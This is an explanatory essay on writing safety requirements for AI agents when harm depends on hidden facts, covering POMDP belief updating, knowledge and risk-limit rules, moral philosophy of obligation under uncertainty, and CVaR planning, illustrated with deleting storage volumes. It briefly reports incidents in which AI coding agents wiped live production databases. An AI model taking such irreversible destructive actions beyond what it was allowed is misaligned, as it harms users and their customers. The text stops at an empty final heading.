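# Safety requirements for AI agents when harm depends on facts they cannot observe

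## How harm can depend on facts an agent cannot see

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands, calling other software and sending messages. Suppose a company asks an agent to delete an unused storage volume, a block of disk space on a cloud provider's machines. Deleting the volume saves a little money and harms nobody if it really is unused, but destroys customer data if it is still live. The agent cannot tell from the request which is the case. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reported that a coding agent made roughly this mistake at the startup PocketOS in the spring of 2026, wiping a live volume and its backups with one call.

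A safety requirement for an AI agent states what the agent must not do, or how rarely it may do it. Requirements are easy enough to write when the agent can observe everything that matters, but harder when it cannot. Whether a deletion does harm, for example, can depend on a hidden fact, which is a fact about the world, the user, the agent's permission or its setting that affects harm and that the agent cannot observe directly.

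### Four kinds of hidden fact

Whether the volume is live is a fact about the world. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) gives another example of such a fact, a gas leak. Switching on a light is useful and safe in most situations, but not when gas is leaking. Facts about the world usually leave traces, such as open connections or a smell of gas, so an agent with the right tools can often discover them.

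Other hidden facts concern the user. For example, a plan for a three-day fast may be harmless for a healthy adult but put someone who takes insulin in hospital, and both may word the request the same way. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) includes user preferences and database contents in the hidden state of a language-model agent's environment. An agent can ask about illness, but users do not always know the answer or want to give it.

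Authorisation means permission from someone entitled to give it, which is different from technical access. An agent that finds a working password can open the account whether or not anyone meant it to. The agent cannot find out whether it has permission by inspecting the account more closely, because permission depends on what a person decided. The only good evidence is a record of that decision or a reply from the person.

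Harm can also depend on whether the agent is in a test or in real use. Deleting a database inside a sandbox, an isolated copy for practice, destroys nothing that anyone needs. The dangerous error is to mistake real use for a test. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that the language model Claude Opus 5 took a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Agents tend to have poor evidence about which setting they are in, since people who build tests try to make them look real.

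Whether a task causes harm can depend on several of these kinds of fact at once. The volume may be unused but belong to another team, in which case the deletion is unauthorised even though no customer loses anything. Distinguishing the kinds of fact matters mainly because they need different evidence. A count of open connections helps establish whether the volume is in use, but not whether anyone approved the deletion.

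### The POMDP

The standard mathematical model for cases like these is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it over from operations research and introduced it to AI researchers with a robot that has to find its way around an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. In their version it has six parts, which the storage volume can illustrate:

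- S, the set of states. A state is a full description of the world, as far as the problem goes. Here there are two to begin with, live and unused, and further states for what holds after a deletion.
- A, the set of actions: delete the volume, look for live connections, ask the owner, leave it alone.
- T, the transition function. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Deleting changes the state for good; looking for connections leaves it as it was.
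- R, the reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state: a small gain for deleting an unused volume, a large loss for deleting a live one, a small cost for looking.
- Ω, the set of observations, such as a label on the volume or the result of a connection test.
- O, the observation function. O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. A fact stays hidden when the same observation can arise in more than one state.

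"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the present state came about. A check is an action taken to learn a hidden fact before a consequential action. In a POMDP, a check is an action like any other. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish between acting and gathering information because, in general, every action does some of both.

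The agent never receives the state itself. What it has is a history, the sequence of its actions and observations so far. The history determines a belief: the probabilities assigned to the possible states of the world, given what the agent has seen and done. The belief support is the set of states to which the belief gives more than zero probability. Writing b(s) for the belief in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after action a and observation o:

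b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × [ Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum in brackets is a prediction, which updates the old belief to account for whatever may have changed since. The factor O corrects this prediction by giving more weight to the states that made the observation likely, and the division rescales the results so that they add up to one. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) mention in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm accidentally left out the prediction step, which gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change.

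If the agent's belief is right, it holds everything in the history that bears on the present state, and the agent could discard the rest. That is a big assumption. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the belief matches the true probabilities because the transition and observation functions used to compute it are correct. If those functions are wrong, the agent can still do the calculation, but it will get a wrong answer and be confident in it.

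Updating the belief support requires much less information. Carr and colleagues do it knowing only which transitions and observations are possible, not their probabilities. The belief support can therefore show whether harm is possible, but not how likely it is.

### The harm condition

A harm condition states which actions count as harmful in which true states of the world. In its simplest form, it is a function H(s, a) that equals 1 when action a does harm in state s, and 0 otherwise. For the volume, H(live, delete) = 1 and every other entry is 0. H does not depend on what the agent believes, so an agent that deletes live data while fully confident that the volume is unused does as much damage as one that knew the data was live.

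The condition also needs a baseline, because harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and someone has to specify the alternative. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action or policy, such as giving a placebo. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility and accept that people may disagree about where to set it. In one of their examples, which involves a hidden fact, a military drone bombs one of two neighbouring camps without clearly identifying it, and hits refugees whom the rebels in the other camp were about to kill. Nobody is worse off than if the drone had done nothing, yet the intuition that it harmed the refugees is strong. The natural baseline for the storage volume is leaving it where it is.

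The probability that an action a does harm is the sum of b(s) over the states in the belief support where H(s, a) = 1. For the deletion, this sum has one term, the belief that the volume is live. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a sum of this form to compute the probability that a robot is keeping a safe distance from pedestrians. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as safe when the total belief in unsafe states stays at or below a fixed constant, which is one way to set a risk limit.

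### The storage volume in numbers

All the figures here are invented. Suppose that 10% of the volumes that people describe as unused are in fact live. Some volumes carry the label "staging", which means that they belong to a rehearsal copy of the company's systems. The label appears on 20% of live volumes, because people copy and rename things carelessly, and on 90% of the others. The agent reads the label on its volume. Live volumes with the label make up 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 of the total and unused ones 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so the belief that this one is live falls to 0.02 ÷ 0.83, or 2.4%. (Had the label been missing, the belief would have risen to 47%.)

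The agent can also check for live connections. The check comes back clear for 5% of live volumes, perhaps because the customers are asleep, and for 95% of the others. Counting through 10,000 imaginary volumes shows where each belief comes from:

| Evidence so far | Live volumes | Unused volumes | Belief that the volume is live |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| "Staging" label | 200 | 8,100 | 2.4% |
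| Label, then a clear check | 10 | 7,695 | 0.13% |
| Label, then a positive check | 190 | 405 | 32% |

After a positive result, the volume is still about twice as likely to be unused as live. The check rarely gives a false alarm, but by this point unused volumes outnumber live ones forty to one, so there are more false alarms than true ones. Even so, deleting the volume is now about thirteen times as likely to cause harm as it was before the check.

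The belief support contains both states throughout, because a live volume could still have this label and return a clear result. Only evidence that a live volume could never produce would remove "live" from the support. A requirement that forbids any action that could do harm in some state of the support would therefore forbid this deletion, whether the probability that the volume is live is 10% or 0.13%.

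The calculation assumes that the label and the check are independent once the true state is fixed. If the volumes that people mislabel are also the ones that customers rarely use, a clear check is weaker evidence than the calculation implies. The result also depends on the starting figure. If 30% of volumes were live instead of 10%, the same label and clear check would leave a 0.5% chance that the volume is live, about four times as high. The chance also rises with time since the check. If one unused volume in a hundred goes into service every hour, an agent that waits an hour after a clear check should put the chance at about 1.1%, mostly because of the wait.

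### Comparing a language-model agent with the model

A language-model agent contains no such table. It has no list of states, and for most real tasks nobody could write one. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent working in a company's digital workspace, whose full state may include service configurations, system logs and the contents of millions of files.

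The agent also does not carry a belief from step to step in the sense defined above. As Chattopadhayay and Halder describe it, the agent maps the text of its history to an action, so two histories that support exactly the same belief can lead to different actions because their wording differs. Asking for explicit beliefs does not guarantee Bayesian updating. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting agent that writes down an updated belief at each step, but states that the language model generates each update without Bayesian inference. Memory can also lose uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that existing memory systems store conclusions from noisy evidence as settled facts, so "probably a staging volume" in one session could become "staging volume" in the next.

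Researchers can estimate something like a model's beliefs from its internal activations. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the state of a simple grid world from the activations of the open model gpt-oss-20b. Before the model began to reason, the probes could tell whether it held a key and whether a door was open, with 100% accuracy in states they had not seen in training. The model's actions were less reliable. In three failures that the researchers describe, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved that way anyway. The whole grid was visible throughout, so the experiment tested how the model uses information, not how it acts when information is missing. Still, the results suggest that a bad action is poor evidence that the model held a false belief.

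The POMDP therefore serves as a standard of comparison for these agents. Someone who sets a requirement can write a small model of the one hidden fact that matters, work out what belief the agent's evidence supported, and compare the agent's action with that belief. The comparison is only as good as the model's numbers, which may be little better than guesses for authorisation or a user's health.

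### Luck and care

Outcomes can be misleading evidence of how well an agent chose. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate planning with a tiger behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. The agent can open a door, for +10 or −100, or listen, for −1. Listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Over a long run, the best policy is to listen until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. By that point, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, so even if it follows the best policy perfectly, it opens the tiger's door about 3% of the time.

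Chattopadhayay and Halder tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on this problem. When it saw only the raw observations, it opened a door on its first turn in every episode, without listening, and succeeded in 32 of 40. When an outside program computed the belief and gave it to the model, it listened 1.45 times on average and succeeded in 38 of 40. The samples are small, and a separate run of the second arrangement succeeded in only 21 of 25. Still, the model usually avoided the tiger without listening and sometimes met it even when given the computed belief.

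The contrast is starker with the storage volume, and it matters because, as *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, many of an agent's critical actions are irreversible, so recognising the problem afterwards repairs nothing. Suppose two agents each handle the 8,300 volumes labelled "staging". The first deletes them all based on the label and destroys 200 live volumes. The second checks each volume and deletes it only after a clear result, which destroys 10 live volumes and leaves 405 unused ones in place. On any single volume, the first agent does no harm 97.6% of the time and the second 99.9% of the time. A record showing only that a volume's data survived is therefore little evidence of which agent handled it, and the record of each of the second agent's 10 losses shows customer data destroyed after a check that found nothing.

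## Writing the requirement over facts or over beliefs

A requirement for the agent that deletes storage volumes is fact-based if compliance depends on the volume's true state, and belief-based if it depends on what the agent's evidence supported at the time of the deletion. Either kind can be absolute or allow some risk, so there are four basic forms. In the table, H is the harm condition, b is the belief that the agent's evidence supports, and r is the risk limit.

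| Form | For the storage volume | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No-harm rule | Never delete a live volume | H(s, a) = 0 in the true state s, every time |
| Knowledge rule | Delete only if you know that the volume is unused | H(s, a) = 0 in every state s of the belief support, every time |
| Average limit | At most a share r of deletions may destroy live data | Pr(harm, given that the agent acts) ≤ r |
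| Per-action limit | Delete only if the probability that the volume is live is at most r | Σₛ b(s) H(s, a) ≤ r, every time |

Two results from the theory of distributed systems, which studies machines that coordinate by exchanging messages, show that these four choices are closely related.

### Rules that allow no harm

If a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know that the condition holds when it acts. Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, calls this the knowledge of preconditions principle. In one example, a bank's cash machines may pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has enough, but the machine refuses to pay her because it has lost contact with the bank. The bank's rule concerns only the state of her account, not what the machine knows. But a disconnected machine cannot distinguish Alice from a customer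 with an empty account, so if it paid her, it would also pay that customer and break the rule.

Here, an agent "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the agent would have the same information it has now. The definition doesn't require a mind. Moses applies it to the switch of a bedside lamp, which in the off position knows that the lamp is not lit.

The proof assumes that the agent's information determines whether it acts. Moses calls actions that satisfy this assumption conscious actions. Suppose that the agent sometimes acts without knowing that the condition holds. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible situation in which the agent has the same information but the condition is false. The agent acts in that situation too, which contradicts the premise that the condition holds whenever it acts.

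The no-harm rule is therefore equivalent to the knowledge rule when each must hold in every possible situation. The knowledge rule implies the no-harm rule because an agent can know only what is true. But a single run can satisfy the no-harm rule and break the knowledge rule. The agent that deletes volumes because of their "staging" label spares live data 97.6% of the time. Those runs all satisfy the no-harm rule, but none satisfies the knowledge rule, because any of those labels could have been on a live volume.

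What an agent knows also depends on which situations count as possible. If the bulb can burn out, Moses's switch does not know that the lamp is shining, even when the switch is on. In another of the examples, an agent must print the largest of several numbers held on different machines. Even after collecting the numbers from all four machines, it does not know the maximum if it cannot rule out a fifth machine. Similarly, an agent that relies on a list of the services using a storage volume needs evidence that the list is complete.

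In the storage example, the belief support always includes "live", so both absolute rules forbid every deletion. One way to allow a few deletions is to change the system. For instance, the platform could refuse all connections to any volume that its owner has marked for disposal, so that no marked volume can be live. Another way is to leave the unlikely states out of the model, so that the agent "knows" a volume is not live only because the model assumes it. This takes much less work, but the guarantee then covers only the states that the modeller included.

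### What an average limit implies about beliefs

Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, extend the principle to requirements that allow some failures. Their main theorem is that an agent's expected belief in a condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts:

E[belief in φ when the agent does a] = Pr(φ holds when the agent does a)

Here φ is the condition, such as "the volume is unused", and both sides cover only the runs in which the agent does a. The proof sorts those runs into groups by the information the agent has when it acts. Within each group, the agent's belief in φ is by definition the share of runs in which φ holds. Averaging these beliefs over the groups, weighted by group size, gives the overall share. Belief here means the probability supported by the agent's information, so the theorem does not cover a probability that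 an overconfident agent reports.

If φ must always hold when the agent acts, the agent's expected belief in φ must be 100%, which is possible only if its belief is 100% every time it acts. This is the same as the absolute principle. If φ must hold with any lower probability, the theorem restricts only the average belief, and the agent's belief when it takes an individual action can be much lower.

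Zamir and Moses illustrate this with two agents, Alice and Bob, who should "fire" together when Alice receives a "go" signal. When Alice fires, Bob must also fire with a probability of at least 95%. The network loses 10% of messages, each independently of the others. Under their protocol, Alice sends Bob two messages. If at least one arrives, Bob replies "yes" and later fires. If neither arrives, he replies "no" and does not fire. Alice fires at the appointed time whatever she hears.

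Both of Alice's messages get lost 1% of the time, so Bob joins in 99% of the time and the protocol easily meets the requirement. But in 0.9% of runs (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9), both messages get lost and Bob's "no" arrives, so Alice fires although she is certain that Bob will not. In 89.1% of runs she hears "yes" and is certain that he will, and in the other 10% she hears nothing and her belief that he will is 99%. Her average belief is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, as the theorem requires.

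The protocol is not sensible, and Zamir and Moses do not recommend it. If Alice did not fire after a "no", the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise from 99% to about 99.9%. In general, whenever an agent acts on a belief below its average, dropping that action raises the average.

### How far the average and the individual action can differ

A strict limit on the average rate of harm leaves less room for very risky actions. Suppose an agent's actions are safe 99% of the time. If more than a tenth of them carried more than a 10% chance of harm, those actions alone would push the rate of harm above 1%. So the agent's belief in safety must be at least 90% in at least 90% of its actions. In general, Zamir and Moses show that if actions are safe with probability 1 − ε², the belief in safety is at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of them. The same reasoning shows that at 99%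 safety, no more than 2% of actions can carry a 50% or higher chance of harm.

An agent can be safe 95% of the time even if its belief in safety is almost always below 95%. Zamir and Moses construct a case in which the belief falls just short of the threshold in almost every run, and rare moments of certainty make up the difference. With figures of 95% and 1% in their construction, the agent's belief is 94.95% in 99 runs out of 100 and 100% in the remaining run. This agent fails a per-action threshold of 95% nearly all the time, but it is hardly dangerous because it misses by only 0.05 percentage points. The size of a miss matters more than how often the agent misses.

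In the storage example, a limit on average harm can miss many high-risk deletions. Suppose that an agent runs the connection check on each of the 8,300 volumes labelled "staging" and then deletes the volume regardless of the result. It destroys all 200 live volumes, which is 2.4% of its deletions, so it passes an average limit of 3%. But in 595 of those deletions, or about 7%, the check has found connections, and the agent deletes the volume despite a 32% chance of harm. With an average of 2.4%, at most 7.5% of deletions could carry a chance that high, so this agent is close to the maximum.

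The 3% limit would also permit an agent to delete three volumes in every hundred while certain they were live, if the other 97 were safe to delete. And an average lets safe deletions for some customers offset harm to others. Of the 200 live volumes this agent destroys, 190 belong to customers whose connections it had just seen.

### When meeting the threshold every time is not enough

Zamir and Moses prove that a per-action limit implies an average limit of the same size, as one would expect, since an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Their proof requires that, given the agent's information, whether the condition holds is independent of whether the agent acts. They call this assumption local-state independence, and their main theorem also needs it.

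Their example of a failure is rather artificial. An agent chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and the condition is that it does not take the first action. Before the toss, the agent's belief in the condition is 50%. So whenever it takes the first action, it has met a 50% threshold even though the condition is false.

The same thing can happen with a more natural condition. Suppose the connection check has come back positive, so there is a 32% chance that the volume is live, and the agent then deletes the volume with a probability of one half. Before it chooses, the chance that customers will lose data is 16%, so its belief that nobody will lose data is 84%, which clears an 80% threshold every time. But when the agent does delete a volume in this situation, customers lose data 32% of the time. The 84% belief was correct, but it was that high partly because the agent might not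 delete the volume.

Independence holds if the agent's information fully determines whether it acts. It also holds if the condition depends only on what is already the case when the agent acts, even if the agent acts at random. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so requirements for them should use conditions that are already true or false when the model acts, such as "the volume is unused" rather than "nobody will lose data". Zamir and Moses mention that messages can also cause trouble, when the condition is that the recipient will respond in a certain way. For an agent that sends emails, it would be safer to set the limit on how likely harm is if it sends the message.

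### Jackson's drug case

Mathematics can relate the forms to one another, but it cannot determine which of them captures what an agent ought to do. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether a person's obligations depend on the facts or on the person's evidence. Much of the recent argument concerns an example by Frank Jackson, which resembles an earlier one by Donald Regan. Smith (2011), in *The "Prospective View" of Obligation*, discusses Michael Zimmerman's numerical version. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug B will partly cure it. One of drugs A and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill has no evidence about which is which.

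| Treatment | Value if A is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50 | −100 | −25 |
| Drug B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | −100 | 50 | −25 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe drug B. Yet she knows that B is not the best treatment, because either A or C is the cure and would do better. A standard that requires the best act given the actual facts therefore rules out the only sensible choice. The rule "Do whatever is most likely to be best" also rules out B, because A and C each have an even chance of being best and B has none.

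For an AI agent, asking first is often like choosing drug B. The best action is to delete the volume at once if it is unused and to leave it alone if it is live. Asking the owner takes up somebody's time in either case, so it is never the best action given the actual facts, although it is often the right thing to do. A requirement that compared each action with the best one in hindsight would penalise every question the agent asked. The no-harm rule avoids this problem, since asking does no harm, but it does not help the agent choose between asking a question and taking a small risk.

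Zimmerman uses the case to argue that obligation depends on evidence. A conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong, and a conscientious Jill would prescribe B, so B cannot be wrong. Peter Graham defends objectivism, the view that wrongness depends on facts outside the agent's perspective, and rejects Zimmerman's first premise. In Hurka's summary (*More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*), Graham replies that Jill can minimise the expected seriousness of the wrong she does. Prescribing B is certain to be a slight wrong, while A and C each carry an even chance of a terrible one.

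Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* also separates wrongness from blame. In one example, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez find a wallet. Somebody has connected the switch to a bomb, and twenty people die. For an objectivist, Chen acted wrongly but is not to blame. Chen would have been to blame for refusing to help, since all the evidence indicated that the switch would only turn on the light. Graham also argues that people who lack information can still use an objective standard. They can use decision theory to weight its verdicts on the possible outcomes by probability, and choose accordingly.

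Smith (2022), in *Moral Decision Guides*, objects that the advice about risk then comes from the decision theory and not from the objective standard. Graham treats this advice as a matter of rationality, so Jill rationally "ought" to prescribe a drug that she morally ought not to prescribe. Smith points out that Graham had rejected rival theories for giving people two conflicting "oughts", and that this reply does the same. Smith prefers a two-tier moral theory, in which an objective standard determines what is right and people who cannot apply it directly use a set of decision guides.

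Belief-based standards face a further difficulty. Smith's 2011 paper applies Zimmerman's argument to one of them, the rule to maximise expected value. In Smith's example, a doctor named Harry can leave a patient's tremor untreated or choose between two treatments. He cannot estimate any of the probabilities, but a reliable colleague has told him that leaving the tremor untreated does not have the highest expected value. The worst side effect of leaving it untreated is losing the use of a foot, while either treatment could lead to the loss of a hand, which is far worse on Smith's figures. Smith thinks that a conscientious doctor would leave the tremor untreated, knowing that this breaks the rule. Zimmerman's reasoning would then require rejecting that rule too, and Smith concludes that the reasoning is faulty.

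I find—

so Harry might begin, if someone asked him for the chance of harm, but he would have no number with which to finish the sentence. A per-action limit can put an AI agent in the same position when the hidden fact is a user's illness or a manager's approval. A requirement that uses probabilities should therefore also state what the agent must do when it has none, and abstaining is the obvious candidate if waiting is cheap.

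The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), doubts that much disagreement remains. On his view, a conscientious person ultimately cares about something objective that comes in degrees, but should decide based on the evidence. The same distinction works well for safety requirements. A requirement should define harm by the facts, but its instruction to the agent has to rely on the agent's evidence.

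### Does a belief-based requirement excuse ignorance?

If a requirement judges an agent by its evidence, the agent can apparently avoid violating it by not looking for evidence. The storage example shows that this is a real problem. The table compares three ways of handling the 8,300 volumes labelled "staging".

| Behaviour | Live volumes destroyed | Highest chance of harm in any deletion | 3% average limit | 3% per-action limit |
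|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without checking | 200 | 2.4% | Passes | Passes |
| Check, then delete anyway | 200 | 32% | Passes | Fails |
| Check, and delete only after a clear result | 10 | 0.13% | Passes | Passes |

The agent that never checks and the agent that ignores its checks destroy the same 200 volumes, but only the second fails the per-action limit. A developer could make the second agent comply by removing its check, and customers would lose just as much data.

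Criminal law has faced the same problem. Under strict liability, a person can be guilty whatever they knew, much as an agent can break the no-harm rule whatever its evidence was. Most serious crimes also depend on the person's state of mind. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should be aware of such a risk, even if they are not. By these definitions, an agent is reckless if it deletes a volume after the check has found connections, and negligent if it deletes one without running an easy check. It is neither if it deletes the volume after a clear result, even if the volume turns out to be live.

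A large risk is reckless only if it is also "unjustifiable." The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the drafters' explanation that a person with a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may knowingly create a substantial risk. A 32% chance of destroying customer data is unjustifiable if the aim is to save a little money on storage, but it might be justifiable if malicious software were spreading from the volume.

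"Consciously" is harder to apply to a language model because it is difficult to establish what a model was aware of. A requirement can instead count the agent as reckless if the warning appeared in its history before it acted.

Negligence depends on a duty to find out. Pongiglione (2021), in *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, gives the example of a driver who should check that nobody is standing behind the car before reversing. The duty to look comes from the duty not to run people over. Philosophers disagree about whether theories that base duties on beliefs can explain such a duty to look. Smith has argued that an important class of them cannot. Swenson's *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (2016) defends them, as does Lee-Stronach's *The Problem of Ignorance* (2020), which uses decision theory to evaluate how much a piece of information matters morally.

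A per-action limit on the chance of harm requires the agent to check before deleting a volume only if the limit is low enough. Deleting a volume based on its label alone has a 2.4% chance of causing harm, so a limit of 1% forces the agent to either check or leave the volume where it is. A limit of 3% allows the deletion, so the requirement has to name the check and forbid deletion without a recent connection test or after a positive result. Naming the check also removes the incentive to stay ignorant, because an agent that deletes a volume without the test violates the requirement even when the volume is unused.

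A safety requirement is meant to decide whether an AI agent is fit for use, and failing to realise that it should check does not make an agent any fitter. Someone who sets a requirement can therefore mostly leave aside the dispute over whether it is fair to hold people responsible for what they did not realise. Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials, notes that punishing people for what they should have been aware of can be unjust. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes two rival views. On one, people are at fault for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. On the other, they are at fault whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

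### Choosing between the forms

For recording harm, only the facts will do. An operator that counted only the reckless cases would have a misleading picture of the damage.

The absolute rules work as instructions where an agent can get conclusive evidence, or evidence strong enough for its designers to treat as conclusive. Such evidence is often available for authorisation. If only the owner can issue an approval for a particular deletion, and the agent can verify it, "delete only with a verified approval" is a workable knowledge rule that needs no probabilities. A rule that required the same certainty about whether a volume is live or a user is ill would usually stop the agent from doing anything useful.

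An average limit suits testing and comparisons between versions of an agent. Testers need to know only what the agent did and what the true state was, and they can set the true state themselves. But an agent can meet an average limit and still make some very bad individual decisions, so the limit is a poor instruction for the agent and a poor standard for reviewing a single incident. A per-action limit with named checks is better for both purposes, but it is harder to apply because someone has to work out what the evidence supported.

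Using both limits can also help testers detect wrong probabilities. If local-state independence holds and the probabilities are right, an agent that never acts above a 1% chance of harm will do harm in at most 1% of its actions in the long run. Suppose testers record harm in 3% of a large number of actions, although the agent calculated that every one was under the limit. Bad luck is then an unlikely explanation, and the first thing to check is the probabilities used in the calculations.

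## Choosing a risk limit and planning whether to act, check, ask or decline

An agent that has found a storage volume labelled "staging" can delete it, check it for live connections, ask someone who knows whether it is in use, or decline the task. A risk limit rules out some of these options but does not rank the rest, and someone has to choose the limit. Choosing the limit and ranking the remaining options both require weighing the possible harm against the value of the task.

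### Five ways to price or cap risk

Let G be the total gain from a run of the agent and C the total harm it does during that run. E stands for expected value, the average over many runs. Planning methods deal with C in five main ways.

| Method | Rule | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Maximise E[G] − λE[C] | A large enough gain outweighs any harm |
| Cap on expected cost | Maximise E[G] with E[C] ≤ d | Safe runs can offset very dangerous ones |
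| Chance constraint | Maximise E[G] with Pr(harm at any step) ≤ r | The size of the harm |
| Cap on the worst cases (CVaR) | Maximise E[G] with CVaR(C, α) ≤ d | Costs outside the worst share α of cases |
| Exclusion | Take action a only if H(s, a) = 0 for every s in the belief support | How unlikely the harm is |

A penalty sets an exchange rate, λ, between harm and gain. If deleting an unused volume were worth 50, destroying a live one carried a penalty of 1,000, and the agent could neither check nor ask, expected reward would favour deletion despite the 2.4% chance that the volume is live. To prevent this, a developer would have to raise the penalty whenever the tasks became more valuable.

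Sometimes no penalty, however large, will make an agent keep to a risk limit. In *Bounded Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Safe-Reachability Objectives*, Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2018) describe a robot that must pick up a cup with one of its hands. It should end up holding the cup with a probability above 80%, and the probability of a collision should stay below 20% whatever the robot observes. The left hand succeeds 90% of the time and the right hand 85%, and each collides 10% of the time. With a reward R for success and a penalty P for a collision, the expected value is 0.9R − 0.1P for the left hand and 0.85R − 0.1P for the right, so the left hand scores higher whatever R and P are. But if the robot uses its left hand and then sees no cup in it, the probability that it has collided rises to 28%, which is over the limit. No observation after using the right hand breaks the requirement,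 so Wang and colleagues' method chooses the right hand.

I think this example is less convincing than it looks.

Both hands collide equally often, so choosing the right hand prevents no collisions and succeeds less often. The right hand meets the limit only because the robot's observations never raise the probability of a collision as far as they can with the left. A limit on beliefs after an action can therefore penalise an agent for finding out that it has done harm. For an irreversible action, it makes more sense to limit the probability of harm that the agent estimates just before acting. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) offers a constraint of this kind, on the belief that accounts for the action but not the observation that follows.

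A constrained POMDP is a POMDP with a cap on expected cost. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives figures for one in a small grid world. Without a cap, the agent earned a reward of 3.898 at a cost of 1.302. A cap of about 0.692 reduced the reward to 3.426. An agent that could see its true position earned 4.162 under the same cap. Seeing its true position would therefore have gained the capped agent more reward (0.74) than removing the cap (0.47), without any extra harm.

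A limit on expected harm usually applies only from the start of a run, so an agent can meet it and still reach a situation in which the rest of its plan is very dangerous. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) instead limits the expected harm from the remaining steps after every history the agent could reach. Its algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) in a reasonable time if the policy can depend on the history and not just the current state. However, the model assumes that the agent can see the state.

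A chance constraint caps the probability that any harm occurs during a run. It doesn't account for the number or severity of harms. It also depends on the whole run, which makes it awkward to use with methods that plan one step at a time. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) solves this planning problem by adding a running total to the state, which turns the chance constraint into an ordinary cap on expected cost.

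Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is roughly the average cost in the worst share α of cases. The general formula is:

CVaR(C, α) = the minimum over w of { w + E[max(C − w, 0)] ÷ α }

If the only possible loss is L, with probability p, then CVaR, the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, is L × min(1, p ÷ α). Suppose L = 1,000 and α = 1%. Before the connection check, the probability that the volume is live is 2.4%, so CVaR is the full 1,000. After a clear check, the probability is 0.13% and CVaR is 130. A CVaR cap of 500 would amount to a cap on probability, allowing deletion only if p is at most 0.5%.

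CVaR is useful when harms differ in size, for instance when some live volumes hold temporary files and others hold customer accounts. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) also notes that CVaR is a "coherent" risk measure. Among other things, this means the measured risk of two losses together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks.

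A planner can apply CVaR to the total cost of a run, to the beliefs the agent might hold next, or to the states that are possible now. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies it to future beliefs and reports lower risk in the worst cases than with ordinary planners. But this method still averages over the states that are possible now, even though the harm from a hidden fact depends on which of those states is the true one. A later paper by the same authors, *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026), applies CVaR to the possible current states instead. This changes only how a planner calculates the cost of each step, so it works with existing planners.

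They tested this version on four simulated problems, with 500 runs of each planner and α = 10%. In a pursuit game, entering a danger zone gained 10 points nine times out of ten and lost 90 otherwise, so the average change in score was zero. One ordinary planner spent 4.03 steps per run in these zones, while its CVaR version spent only 0.04. In a task of pushing an object past an obstacle, collisions fell from 2.79 to 1.66 per run, but the success rate also fell, from 64% to 33%. All four problems included random penalties with known odds, so the results do not isolate the effect of hidden facts.

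Exclusion is the knowledge rule again, so it forbids every deletion in the storage example.

### The storage-volume decision

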